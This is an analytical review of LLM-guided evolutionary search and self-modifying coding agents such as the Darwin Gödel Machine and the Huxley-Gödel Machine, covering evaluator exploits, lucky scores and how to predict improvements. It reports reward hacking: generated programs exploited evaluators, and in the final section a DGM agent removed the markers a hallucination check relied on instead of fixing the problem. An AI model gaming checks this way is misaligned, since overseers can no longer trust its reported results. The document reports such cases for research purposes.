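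The mathematical evaluators check the finished object, which leaves less room for exploits, but Beck and colleagues still observed some in the problem on sums and differences of sets. They added several checks in response. One limits the size of the numbers, because very large ones could overflow 64-bit arithmetic and produce a wrong count.

How often exploits appear depends on the model as well as the evaluator. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 118 of the best transaction schedules that Oved and colleagues checked were complete, but three of the best Cloudcast programs still gave false prices.

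### Lucky scores and hidden tests

Random noise in the evaluator's scores can also cause false jumps, even when no program exploits the evaluator. The highest-scoring program then tends to be lucky as well as good. A lucky score on a small set of test questions may disappear when the program is tested again, whereas a circle packing found by luck is still valid and anyone can recheck it.

Gideoni and colleagues found this when they used evolution to design scaffolds, programs that combine several calls to a language model to answer a question. They chose scaffolds by their accuracy on the 2024 questions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and tested them on the 2025 questions. Accuracy fell by more than 10% for the scaffolds found by automated search, but by about 5% for a majority vote among several answers. Repeating the 2024 evaluation ten times also gave lower scores than those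 recorded during the search.

If 50 scaffolds are equally good and chance shifts each score by a standard deviation of two percentage points, the best score will be about 4.5 points too high on average. Gideoni and colleagues therefore suggest a brief first test for every scaffold and a longer one for the top 20%. With this step and a more robust way to compare scaffolds, independent sampling found a better scaffold that also did well on the 2025 questions.

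A program can also overfit the evaluator's test cases. When Pelleriti and colleagues rescored their contest programs on hidden tests, nine runs had ratings that fell despite a better public score. These runs came from all four frameworks: three of eight for EvoX, three of nine for OpenEvolve, two of six for ShinkaEvolve and one of seven for GEPA.

One framework could gain points on a problem where another lost them. On one contest problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610. On another, ShinkaEvolve gained points and the other three frameworks lost them. Only three of the nine losses exceeded 200 points. The largest, 1,995 points for OpenEvolve, is big enough that the program may have crashed or run out of time on some hidden tests, rather than merely fitted the public ones too closely.

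## Can population statistics predict the next improvement?

When a search plateaus, its best score is little help in deciding whether to keep waiting, but changes in the population might signal a coming improvement. Zhang and colleagues examined several population statistics in their runs of 15 language models on eight tasks.

The data can show whether models with more varied candidates end up with better scores, but this comparison of finished runs is easy to confuse with testing, within runs, whether the state of the population in one generation predicts an improvement in the next. Only the second analysis could help someone decide whether to wait for an improvement, and it found only weak predictors.

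Each combination of model and task had two runs of 30 generations, both from the same starting population. For two of the tasks, the appendix gives five new candidates per generation instead of ten. The loop had no islands or grid, and it drew parents from the best 20% of the population. The tasks were to find short routes through 30 or 60 cities, write prompts for summarizing dialogues or simplifying text, find equations for two oscillating systems, and write packing rules for two sets of items. Candidates were programs only in the equation and packing tasks, and were lists of cities or pieces of text in the others.

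### Novelty and entropy

A candidate's novelty is its distance from the nearest earlier candidate. For routes, the distance is the share of connections between cities that two routes don't have in common, so two 30-city routes with 24 shared connections are 0.2 apart. For prompts, it is the distance between numerical representations of their meaning. For equations and packing rules, it depends on their outputs for a fixed set of inputs, so two programs with different code but the same outputs have a distance of zero.

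Novelty describes one candidate at a time. To describe how a whole generation is spread out, the researchers used an entropy:

g_i = Σ_j w_j K(x_i, x_j)

q_i = g_i / Σ_k g_k

H = −Σ_i q_i ln q_i

- x_i is the position of candidate i in a space where similar candidates are close together.
- K is a measure of closeness that is 1 for identical candidates and approaches 0 for distant ones.
- g_i is the density of candidates around candidate i, and q_i is its share of the total.
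- w_j is a weight. It is 1 for every candidate in spatial entropy, and the candidate's score in fitness-weighted entropy.

Zhang and colleagues interpret high spatial entropy as a sign that a generation is widely spread, but the printed formula does not quite measure spread. The table shows the formula's value for four candidates that are either identical (K = 1) or very far apart (K = 0). The last column shows a common alternative, which measures density at four fixed places in the space instead of at the candidates.

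| Arrangement of the four candidates | Entropy, printed formula | Entropy, fixed places |
|---|---|---|
| All in one place | 1.386 | 0 |
| Three in one place, one far away | 1.314 | 0.562 |
| Two pairs, far apart | 1.386 | 0.693 |
| All far apart | 1.386 | 1.386 |

With the printed formula, a tight cluster and a complete scatter have the same entropy, because within each, every candidate has the same number of neighbours. Entropy falls only when some candidates have more neighbours than others. If entropy is calculated over fixed places instead, it rises steadily from the cluster to the scatter, which matches the researchers' interpretation. It is unclear which version their software calculates. If it follows the printed formula, a low-entropy generation is a dense group with a few outliers, not simply a concentrated one.

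Fitness-weighted entropy is less ambiguous. If one of the two pairs scores 0.9 and the other 0.1, the entropy falls from 1.386 to 1.018 with the printed formula and from 0.693 to 0.325 with fixed places. In both cases, a low value means that most of the good candidates are in one region.

### Which runs end with better scores

To compare finished runs, the researchers fitted regressions to 119 combinations of model and task. Each coefficient in the table is the change in the final score, in standard deviations, when a predictor rises by one standard deviation. The zero-shot score is the best of 12 answers the model wrote without evolutionary search.

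| Predictor | Coefficient | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Average novelty over the run | −0.03 | 0.1% |
| Novelty at the start | −0.04 | 0.2% |
| Zero-shot score | 0.32 | 10.3% |
| Rate of improvement events | 0.45 | 19.8% |
| Zero-shot score and rate together | 0.23 and 0.39 | 24.6% |

Novelty did not help predict the final score. One reason may be that low novelty can have opposite causes. A run produces near-copies when it has almost reached the best possible solution, but also when it is stuck on a bad one.

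The rate of improvement events, meaning the share of generations that raised the best-so-far score, looks like a much better predictor, but it is partly a measure of the outcome itself. A run's total gain equals the number of improving generations multiplied by the average size of an improvement. Every model began a task with the same population, so more improvements mean a higher final score unless the improvements are smaller. Some correlation between the rate and the final score is therefore almost guaranteed.

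Given this arithmetic, the rate explains surprisingly little of the variance, only a fifth. Much of the rest must come from the sizes of the improvements, which the rate does not measure. The rate of a whole run is also unknown until the run is over, so a forecast would have to use the rate in, say, the first ten generations to predict the gain in the last twenty. The study does not test this.

The zero-shot score doesn't have this problem, because it comes from separate answers. Averaged over all tasks, its correlation with the final score across the 15 models is about 0.88, compared with 0.50 for the best score in the first generation. It could therefore help a user choose a model before a search begins. There are exceptions, such as Mistral-24B-Instruct, which ranked seventh by zero-shot score but had the highest final average, ahead of GPT-4o. The zero-shot score also can't be used to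 predict when a run will improve, because it is measured before the run starts.

### How often a child beats its parents

Zhang and colleagues argue that good models succeed as "local refiners" that make many small improvements to the candidates in their prompt. They measured this with the refinement rate, the share of valid new candidates that score higher than their parents. They also measured the average distance between parents and children.

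A regression on the zero-shot score and the parent-to-child distance explained 20.4% of the variance in final scores, with larger distances associated with worse results. Adding the refinement rate raised the explained share to 36.7% and shrank the coefficient for distance from −0.33 to −0.02. Large steps therefore seem to hurt results mainly because they produce a better candidate less often. The refinement rate had a coefficient of 0.53, the largest in the study.

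This is less circular than the result for improvement events, because a child can beat its parents without setting a new best score. But the two are closely related. In most tasks the population held up to 40 candidates, so the parents came from the best eight, and a child that beat them was often close to a new best. The refinement rate also comes from the same run as the final score it is used to explain.

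Tests that varied the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, gave mixed support for a link between refinement rate and final score. For two Mistral models on the route task, temperatures with higher refinement rates tended to produce better final scores, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.92. On an equation task, the correlations were 0.49 and 0.32, and neither was statistically significant with only eight temperatures tested.

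The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers replaced part of each generation with candidates from a model that had a similar zero-shot score but refined less well. For the 60-city route task, for example, they mixed Mistral-7B into a search by Mistral-24B. Mistral-7B scored slightly higher zero-shot on route tasks (18.5 against 11.6), but reached only 46.9 after evolution, compared with 75.0 for Mistral-24B.

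The final score fell sharply on the route task and on a packing task as the share of candidates from the weaker refiner grew. The effect on summarization prompts was smaller and less consistent. The researchers set the share themselves, so the result isn't circular, and it shows that the choice of proposer affects the outcome even when zero-shot scores are similar. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in more than their refinement rate, so the experiment can't prove that refinement was the cause.

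### From one generation to the next

The within-run analysis comes closest to a forecast. The researchers used statistics from generation t to explain how often the best score improved in generation t + 1. For comparison, they also ran a regression with the statistics and the improvement frequency taken from the same generation. The table gives the change in improvement frequency, in standard deviations, for a rise of one standard deviation in each statistic. Asterisks mark coefficients significant at the 5% level.

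| Statistic in generation t | Improvement in generation t | Improvement in generation t + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Generation number | −0.250* | −0.193* |
| Fitness-weighted entropy | −0.073* | −0.074* |
| Average novelty × spatial entropy | −0.090* | −0.051* |
| Average novelty | 0.070* | 0.016 |
| Highest novelty | 0.029 | 0.006 |
| Spatial entropy | −0.015 | 0.012 |

Average novelty has a positive effect within the same generation but, on its own, no detectable effect on the next. Part of the same-generation effect is automatic, because an exact copy of an earlier candidate has zero novelty and can't set a new best score. A generation full of copies therefore has low novelty and no improvement.

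The remaining effect is the interaction between novelty and spatial entropy. When entropy is one standard deviation below average, a similar rise in novelty raises the next generation's outcome by 0.067 standard deviations, but when entropy is one standard deviation above average, the same rise lowers the outcome by 0.035. If entropy does measure how concentrated the population is, new ideas seem to help when the rest of the population is concentrated but not when it is scattered.

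The effect is too small to be much use in practice. If a typical generation has a 20% chance of an improvement, more novelty in a concentrated population would raise that chance to about 22% or 23%. Zhang and colleagues describe this interaction between novelty and concentration as the strongest signal, but the coefficient for the generation number is almost four times as large. The generation number is the better predictor, but only because improvements become rarer as the search goes on.

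The coefficient for fitness-weighted entropy suggests that improvements are less likely when good candidates are spread over several regions. The loop in this study had no islands or grids, so the result is only weak evidence about archives that protect their separate branches, although it seems to contradict the reasoning behind them.

Even these small effects could partly reflect elapsed time. The regression assumes that the outcome falls by the same amount with each generation, but under the 1/k rule of record theory, the chance of a new best falls quickly at first and then slowly, from 50% in the second generation to 10% in the tenth and 3% in the thirtieth. Any statistic that changes in a similar way, as entropy may when a search converges, could appear to predict the outcome because it captures the part of the time effect that a straight line misses.

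The researchers fitted and judged every regression in the appendix on the same data, and they call the state of the current generation a "weak predictor" of the next. They see some structure because the regression for the next generation leaves less variance unexplained, 0.66 compared with 0.78. However, that regression can't include improvements in the first generation, because no generation comes before it. Improvements are most frequent early on, so leaving out the first generation probably reduces the variance whether or not the predictors are any good. Judging by the number of observations, each one also appears to combine the two repeats, in which case the regression doesn't describe single runs.

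The study counts improvements of any size, so none of these results is specifically about jumps. For one set of packing problems, the score is the average number of bins over 20 examples, so an improvement can be as small as 0.05 bins. For the other set, which has five examples, the minimum is 0.2 bins. A statistic could predict many tiny improvements and miss every large one, or the reverse.

Zhang and colleagues published the study in July 2026, but most of the models in it date from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1. The relation between novelty and success may differ for newer models, which can write longer programs and make larger changes to a program without breaking it.

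### Late improvements

Several other studies found improvements close to the end of a run. A user who assumes that improvements become rarer with time, and so stops after the first long plateau, might miss them. In *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning*, Phung, Drexler and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve with the model Kimi K2.5 on seven planning problems, such as delivering packages with a fleet of vehicles. The evolved programs choose which parts of a problem a planner should examine to estimate the remaining cost of a plan.

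For all seven problems, most of the gain came within the first five of 100 iterations. This resembles the early gains and long plateaus in EvoTrace. But for six of the problems, the search found its best program at iteration 50 or later, including iteration 90 for Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) and iteration 99 for Transport (the package problem). The exception was Satellite, where the search found its best program at iteration 9 and gained very little overall.

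Phung and colleagues conclude that the six problems need sustained exploration, but chance would also produce late best programs. If scores were draws from a fixed distribution, the best of 100 would be equally likely to appear at any iteration. There would then be about a 17% chance that at least two of seven runs find their best program at iteration 90 or later, and about a 7% chance that at least six do so at iteration 50 or later. The pattern leans towards sustained progress, but seven runs are too few to settle the matter.

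Childsnack and Transport were also the only problems on which the evolved program beat every standard method, by one test task out of 30 in each case. The late improvements may have contributed, but the researchers tested only the final programs.

A larger benchmark allows a better comparison with chance. *Frontier-Eng* (Chi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 47 engineering tasks, from battery charging to lightweight tower design. It combined two models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, with three search systems: OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and the tree-search method ABMCTS. The table gives medians over the tasks. The last row gives those that record theory predicts for draws from a fixed distribution, with the number of improvements calculated for 100 iterations.

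| Model and system | Position of last improvement | Number of improvements | Longest plateau, share of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, OpenEvolve | 0.70 | 5.5 | 0.51 |
| Opus 4.6, ShinkaEvolve | 0.44 | 4 | 0.62 |
| Opus 4.6, ABMCTS | 0.53 | 4 | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS, OpenEvolve | 0.53 | 6 | 0.57 |
| GPT-OSS, ShinkaEvolve | 0.64 | 5 | 0.45 |
| GPT-OSS, ABMCTS | 0.30 | 3 | 0.72 |
| Fixed distribution | 0.50 | 4 or 5 | 0.61 |

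A position of 0.70 means the last improvement came 70% of the way through the run. Most values are close to those for a fixed distribution, in which a typical run spends about 60% of its length on a single plateau. Opus 4.6 with OpenEvolve and GPT-OSS with ShinkaEvolve kept improving somewhat longer than expected by chance, while GPT-OSS with ABMCTS stopped earlier. The late improvements were mostly small. The median run made 89% to 99% of its total gain in its first quarter, depending on the combination.

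Chi and colleagues also ran OpenEvolve with GPT-OSS for 500 iterations on each task. The frequency of improvements fell roughly as 1/t, where t is the iteration, as record theory predicts. The median number of improvements per task was 7, close to the average of 6.8 expected from 500 draws from a fixed distribution. They chose the form of the curve in advance and checked only how well it fitted, so they didn't rule out a slightly faster or slower decline.

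Although the timing of the improvements looked random, later proposals did build on earlier ones. On ten of the tasks, the researchers divided a budget of 256 proposals among one to 16 separate runs. If the proposals had been independent draws from a fixed distribution, dividing them would have made no difference. But the average score was 1% lower with two or four runs than with one, 3% lower with eight and 9% lower with 16.

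The sizes of the improvements followed a similar rule. Across tasks, the median fifth improvement was about a fifth as large as the first. Like an average curve, a median can hide a single run with a large late jump.

*Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (2026) describes such a case, in which a separate agent can change the search procedure when progress stops. On a task to speed up a piece of low-level code, its system, AEvo, improved suddenly late in the run and had the best result of eight methods after 100 rounds. The paper attributes step-like gains after plateaus to these changes of procedure. If that is right, population statistics from before the change would have predicted the improvement poorly, because they described a search under the old procedure.

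### What a real forecast would need

A forecast must be tested on complete runs that played no part in its design, preferably including runs on other tasks and with other models. Holding back random generations isn't enough, because neighbouring generations of one run share most of their population. The forecast must also use only information available when it is made. Zhang and colleagues scale novelty by its lowest and highest values over all generations of a task. This is fine for explaining finished runs, but nobody knows those values halfway through a run.

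The forecast should give calibrated probabilities, so that when it gives a 20% chance of improvement, one follows about 20% of the time. Calibration alone is easy to achieve by always forecasting the average rate, but that doesn't help an observer decide which run to continue.

The forecast must therefore also beat a baseline based only on how much time has passed. The *Frontier-Eng* results suggest using the waiting times from record theory. After 100 proposals, these give a 17% chance of an improvement in the next 20 and an 80% chance in the next 400. A more exact baseline would use improvement rates from earlier runs of the same search.

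Even a useful statistic would have trouble demonstrating an advantage over the clock. Suppose the baseline gives every run a 17% chance of improving in the next 20 proposals, and a new statistic correctly divides the runs into two equal groups, one with a 25% chance and one with an 8% chance. Runs in the first group are three times as likely to improve, but the statistic would lower the Brier score only from 0.139 to 0.132, or by 5%. The Brier score is a common measure of accuracy, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for an improvement, 0 for none). With one forecast per run, it would take about 300 test runs for the expected gain to be twice its standard error. EvoTrace has 121 runs, and they cover many different tasks.

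Work on language model training runs shows why forecasts need to be compared with a baseline. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), language models forecast how partly finished training runs would end, and the baseline was persistence, which assumes that the current order of the runs will last. In a test of which runs to keep, the forecasting models beat persistence in 26 comparisons, tied in 366 and lost in 141. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was well calibrated, since the ranges it gave were meant to contain the final value 80% of the time and did so in 80% of 308 runs. But choosing by its forecasts found the best run in 15 of 33 groups, compared with 23 for persistence.

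Tests of this kind must also account for runs that end without an improvement. If a run stops at proposal 500, we know only that the wait for the next improvement was longer than the plateau observed. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, estimates the hazard from complete and incomplete cases together. *On the Probability of First Success in Differential Evolution* (2026) applies this method to an older kind of evolutionary search that doesn't use language models. Successes came in short clusters rather than at a constant rate. In most of the successful cases, the highest constant rate that was still a safe lower bound was 10 to 100 times smaller than the hazard observed once successes had begun. A forecast that assumes a constant hazard could therefore be badly wrong even if its average is right.

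No known study of language-model-guided search meets all of these requirements, though one may exist. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (Yin, Liu and Qi, 2026) comes closest, with a statistical test for systems that improve prompts and written skills. The test compares each proposal with the current version, task by task, and raises an alarm when the expected gain seems to have fallen below a chosen minimum. Under its assumptions, it limits how often false alarms occur while proposals are still worthwhile. It detects when useful progress has faded, but doesn't estimate the probability that progress will resume.

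Forecasting jumps would take even more data than forecasting improvements. Researchers would have to decide in advance how large an improvement must be to count as a jump. Otherwise, they could choose a threshold that makes the forecast look good. They would also need enough jumps to test the forecast. If only 3% of runs contain one, as with FunSearch's 512-point cap sets, 300 test runs would include about nine. None of the statistics in this analysis uses the record of a program's descendants. That record might distinguish programs that will lead to improvements from those that won't before the best score improves.

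## Self-modifying coding agents: predicting which ancestor will pay off

Research on coding agents that edit their own code has compared an agent's own task score with its descendants' results so far as predictors of future progress. The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses parents mainly by their own scores, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine pools the results of all an agent's descendants. The pooled result seems to be the better way to choose a parent, but it doesn't predict when the next jump will come or how large it will be.

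### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its name from Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* (2003), which describes a theoretical program that rewrites its own code when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes to a real agent, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* replaces the proof with a test on a coding benchmark.

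Each agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is a program built around a language model. The model never changes, but the agent can edit the program, including its tools, instructions and way of working. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and replacing whole files. Each of the 80 iterations produces one new agent:

1. **Parent selection.** DGM draws a parent from the archive.
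2. **Diagnosis.** A separate reasoning model usually reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes a general improvement.
3. **Self-modification.** The parent carries out the proposal in its own code, which produces a child.
4. **Testing.** The child attempts ten benchmark tasks, and more if it does well.
5. **Storage.** The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent.

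He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, a reanalysis of DGM's public logs, gives the weight of each agent in the draw as

σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c)

where s is the share of tasks the agent solves, c is its number of children, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has nine children gets a weight of 0.050. A childless agent that solves only 20% gets almost the same, 0.047. DGM thus uses the number of children to spread its attempts, but ignores how well those children did.

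### Gains with and without the archive

Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, agents fix reported problems in real Python projects. Polyglot has shorter tasks in several programming languages. The first agent scored 20.0% on SWE-bench and 14.0% on Polyglot. The table gives the best score from the full system and from three reduced versions.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
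|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive made almost no progress, because a bad edit became the starting point for all later edits. The Polyglot scores come from 50 tasks. On all 225 tasks, the best agent solved 30.7% and the first agent 14.2%, a gain about a third smaller than on the 50.

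Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the result was fairly stable. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and the public logs contain only one run for each version they cover. Newer models also score much higher. In an experiment from August 2026, an agent with an open model scored 68.3% on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench before it had edited itself.

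### Ancestors that scored worse than their parents

Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, created at iterations 4 and 56, scored below their parents, yet their descendants later beat every earlier agent. A search that accepts only improvements would have discarded both. Zhang and colleagues conclude that DGM benefits from keeping weaker agents as stepping stones. In support of this, a version that always edits the best agent scored lower.

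A step down doesn't necessarily mean that the search crossed a valley. In this run, He found that an edit raised the score by 1.1 points on average, with a standard deviation of 7.2. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 44% of children score below their parents, so two such steps are unsurprising. Some of the variation is measurement noise, which He puts at up to 3.3 points, so an agent that appears slightly worse than its parent may actually be slightly better.

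Unlike the first agent, the best ones could view and replace individual lines, make several attempts at a task, and use a model to choose among the attempts. The finished family tree shows that one early agent, number 24, was the ancestor of a large group of successful agents, but it doesn't show whether anyone could have recognized that agent's importance when it first appeared.

### Better edits or more selection

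DGM's design assumes that agents that are better at coding are also better at improving themselves. If so, progress should speed up as the agents get better. There was no sign of this in the SWE-bench run. Edits made by higher-scoring parents did not produce larger gains, and the average gain fell by 2.1 points every ten generations. Children inherited most of their parent's advantage, so a parent's score helped predict its child's score, but not how much the child would improve on its parent.

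The edits did not seem to target the failures that prompted them, either. Across 145 edits, the child solved the task shown to the diagnosing model 8.3% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the parent's other failed tasks. If the edits had raised the chance of solving the chosen task by eight percentage points, He's test would have detected it about 89% of the time. The edits could still have been useful in general, since the prompt asked for general improvements.

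He then simulated the search with edits that were equally likely to help or harm, using the spread, noise and failure rates measured in the logs. The median best score was 51%, close to the 50% that DGM reached. Without an archive, the simulation reached 24% and the real run 23%. Selection among random changes is enough to produce DGM's curve. But he took the simulation's settings from the same runs, so the match doesn't rule out other explanations.

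The one clear advantage of self-editing was that it produced more working agents. On SWE-bench, 43% of attempts produced a working agent in the first half of the run and 55% in the second. When the first agent made all the edits, the rate fell from 42% to 23%, perhaps because it was unfamiliar with the later agents' code. More working agents means more candidates for selection, even if the average edit is no better.

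### Pooling the results of descendants

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, first released in October 2025, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent's own score is a poor guide to its value as a parent. They call an agent and all its descendants a clade, a term from biology. They want to know the score that the best agent in the clade will have reached by the end of the search. They prove that a search that knew the expected value of this score could match the original Gödel machine, under assumptions that include that only the final agent counts and that every edit uses the same amount of the search budget.

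Nobody knows that value during a search, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) estimates it with the pooled success rate

P(a) = S(a) / (S(a) + F(a))

- S(a) is the number of tasks that agent a and all its descendants have solved.
- F(a) is the number of tasks they have failed.

The table shows an invented family tree with two possible parents, A and B. Each has two children, and every agent has attempted 20 tasks.

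| Agent | Own result | Children's results | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 20 (60%) | 10 of 20 and 9 of 20 | 31 of 60 (52%) |
| B | 10 of 20 (50%) | 13 of 20 and 14 of 20 | 37 of 60 (62%) |

B is the better choice by the pooled result, even though A itself scored higher, because both of B's children did better than B and both of A's did worse than A.

HGM uses Thompson sampling rather than always taking the agent with the highest pooled result. It draws a random value for each agent from a range of plausible success rates and picks the agent with the highest value. An agent's range narrows as it gets more test results, and HGM also narrows all the ranges as the budget runs out. In a choice between A and B alone, HGM would pick B about 86% of the time early in the search and about 99% of the time with a quarter of the budget left. The children are candidates too, so HGM might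 well choose B's better child instead.

Before A and B have children, their pooled results are just their own scores, and A would win about 73% of the time. The pooled statistic adds nothing until an agent has descendants, so the search must edit an agent and test its children to learn whether it is a good parent. In a tree where each new agent's parent is chosen at random, about half the agents have no children at any given time. These always include the newest agents, so the statistic adds no information about a promising new program when it first appears.

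HGM also separates testing from editing, so it can stop testing a weak agent after a few tasks. It allows roughly N^0.6 agents after N tests, or about 55 after 800 tests. Early results can mislead when many tests run in parallel, because easy tasks usually finish first. Wang and colleagues saw many agents succeed on their first ten tasks and then do much worse.

### Correlations in finished trees

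To test the statistic, Wang and colleagues took finished search trees and recorded the highest score among each agent's descendants. They then calculated how closely each predictor correlated with that score. For DGM and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), an earlier system that always edits its best version so far, the predictor was the agent's own score. The weighted columns give more weight to predictions based on more tests.

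| Predictor | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score (SICA) | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Own score (DGM) | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Pooled result (HGM) | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

The pooled result did best in every column, though only narrowly in the unweighted SWE-bench comparison. The researchers left the agent itself and the whole branch containing its best descendant out of the pool, because including that descendant would have made the test circular. In the family tree above, they would predict the 14 of 20 reached by B's better child from the 13 of 20 reached by B's other child. An agent needs at least two children for this, so the test leaves out the agents for which prediction is hardest.

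It is also a test in hindsight, because the remaining branches can include agents that the search created after the best descendant, which would not have been available for a forecast. A fairer test would stop the search partway, calculate the statistic, and compare it with the best score among children created afterwards.

The search itself could produce part of the correlation. HGM gives more children to clades with high pooled results, and a clade with more children has more chances of a high score. By He's estimate, edits in DGM vary by 6.4 points after removing noise. If edits in HGM vary as much, the best of ten children will score about six points higher on average than the best of two, even when their parents are equally good. Giving every agent the same number of new children would remove this effect.

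The three predictors also seem to have been tested on different trees. SICA's weighted and unweighted correlations are identical, as they would be if the data came from SICA's own runs, where every agent takes the same number of tests. If so, some of HGM's advantage could be due to the shape of its trees.

Even a real correlation between pooled scores and the best descendant's score wouldn't prove that some agents are better at improving themselves. Relatives share most of their code, so they tend to score similarly, and pooling many test results measures their common level more accurately than one agent's score does. A pooled score could therefore predict the best descendant even if every agent made equally good edits. The reason for the correlation may not matter when choosing a parent, but it matters for a forecast, because a high common level doesn't imply that a large gain is coming.

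### Two more tasks solved

Wang and colleagues gave each method the same initial agent, the same newer models and 800 tests. The initial agent scored 40.0% on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 20.3% on Polyglot.

| Method | SWE-bench | Computing time | Polyglot | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 50.0% | Stuck after 360 tests | 25.4% | 572 CPU-hours |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 CPU-hours | 27.1% | 2,385 CPU-hours |
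| HGM | 56.7% | 517 CPU-hours | 30.5% | 347 CPU-hours |

HGM beat DGM by two tasks out of 60 on SWE-bench. The Polyglot percentages are consistent with a set of 59 tasks, in which case the lead there would also be two tasks. Differences this small could easily be luck. HGM's time savings are larger, but they come partly from running edits and tests in parallel, which is unrelated to predicting good parents.

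A longer search with 8,000 tests raised the agent's score on the full set of 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks from 53.2% to 61.4%. Much of the gain carried over to tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used, where the agent improved from 34.8% to 40.1%. Neither result shows how much the parent statistic contributed, because Wang and colleagues did not repeat this search with another way of choosing parents.

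### A ranking without a date

The pooled result can rank parents, which is useful for choosing which one to edit next. But someone watching a search on a plateau needs to know the hazard of a sudden improvement at the next edit, and the ranking doesn't provide it. Two agents with pooled results of 62% and 52% would be ranked the same way whether the hazard was 1% for both or 20% for both.

The statistic doesn't predict the size of a jump either, even though it is meant to estimate a future best score. It is an average over a clade, so it can't exceed the best score in that clade. B's pooled result is 62%, but one of its children has already reached 70%. To forecast with the statistic, researchers would have to learn from earlier runs how pooled results relate to later gains and how many edits those gains take.

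Descendants also provide little evidence about an unexplored direction. If a new tool would help only after two further changes, the first children may look no better than their parent, and the clade's pooled result may even fall. HGM's random draws give the clade some chance of another attempt, but that chance shrinks as failures accumulate and the budget runs out.

### Sharing discoveries between branches

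*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) chooses parents without using results from their descendants. It multiplies each agent's score by the square root of its novelty, meaning how much the set of tasks it solves differs from those of its four nearest neighbours. An agent with a score of 0.60 and a novelty of 0.04 gets 0.12, while one with a score of 0.45 and a novelty of 0.09 gets 0.135, so the weaker but more novel agent becomes a parent first.

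GEA picks two parents at a time and shows each the other's code changes and test logs. It scored 71.0% on SWE-bench and 88.3% on Polyglot. The GEA researchers re-ran DGM with the same models and about the same number of agents, and it scored 56.7% and 68.3%. GEA differs from DGM in both how it selects parents and how agents share code changes and logs, so the comparison can't show whether novelty helped to identify good parents.

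Sharing did help useful tools spread. Of nine important tools, the best GEA agent had eight and the best DGM agent had five. DGM had discovered the other four in separate branches, but its best agent never got them. The best GEA agent also had 17 ancestors, compared with nine for DGM's. This difference is partly automatic, because every GEA agent draws on two parents.

GEA's curves rise fastest in the middle and later stages, and Weng and colleagues suggest this may come from the variety the archive has built up. But they also switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 two-thirds of the way through the SWE-bench run and halfway through the Polyglot run. The re-run of DGM had the same switch, so the switch doesn't explain GEA's lead. It could explain some of the late acceleration, though, and that part could not have been predicted from the archive's statistics.

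A full SWE-bench run cost about $13,000. At that price, the 300 test runs needed to confirm a modest forecasting advantage would cost about $3.9 million.

### Better evidence for each edit

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, kept HGM's way of choosing parents but gave the editing agent more to work with. Besides a single failure, it can see the same agent's work on two tasks, or another branch's attempt at the task it failed. With 200 tests and 24 edits, this system (MGM) and HGM produced the following scores:

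| Benchmark | First agent | HGM | MGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot subset | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |

If the difference is real, a clade's prospects depend on the information its agents receive as well as on the agents themselves. Pooled results from one editing procedure could then be a poor guide to how the clade will do under another.

The Polyglot result needs repeating. MGM scored 79.7% without the comparison across tasks and 74.6% without the comparison across branches, so it lost almost all of its lead over HGM when either one was removed. The two comparisons may only work well together, or the full system may have had a lucky run. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited the number of repeats.

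Their experiment also independently re-runs HGM and confirms that it can improve an agent with different models. The improvement didn't always transfer. HGM's Polyglot agent scored 13.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, compared with 16.7% for the first agent. The re-run compares only final scores, so the evidence for the correlations between pooled results and later success still comes from the original paper.

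*Hyperagents* (2026) lets agents change the procedure that proposes improvements, which DGM keeps fixed. According to the paper, DGM's progress depends on better coders also being better at modifying themselves. Agents that can improve at self-modification separately might produce better descendants without scoring higher on benchmarks themselves. Their scores would then be an even weaker guide to how well their descendants will do, and their older descendants would reflect a procedure they no longer use.

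### Oversight between tests

Zhang and colleagues warn that if the benchmark leaves out safety, self-modification could amplify unwanted behaviour over the generations. In a separate experiment, they used DGM to reduce hallucination, such as false claims to have used a tool. In another exploit of the scorer, one agent got a high score by removing the markers that the check relied on, without solving the problem.

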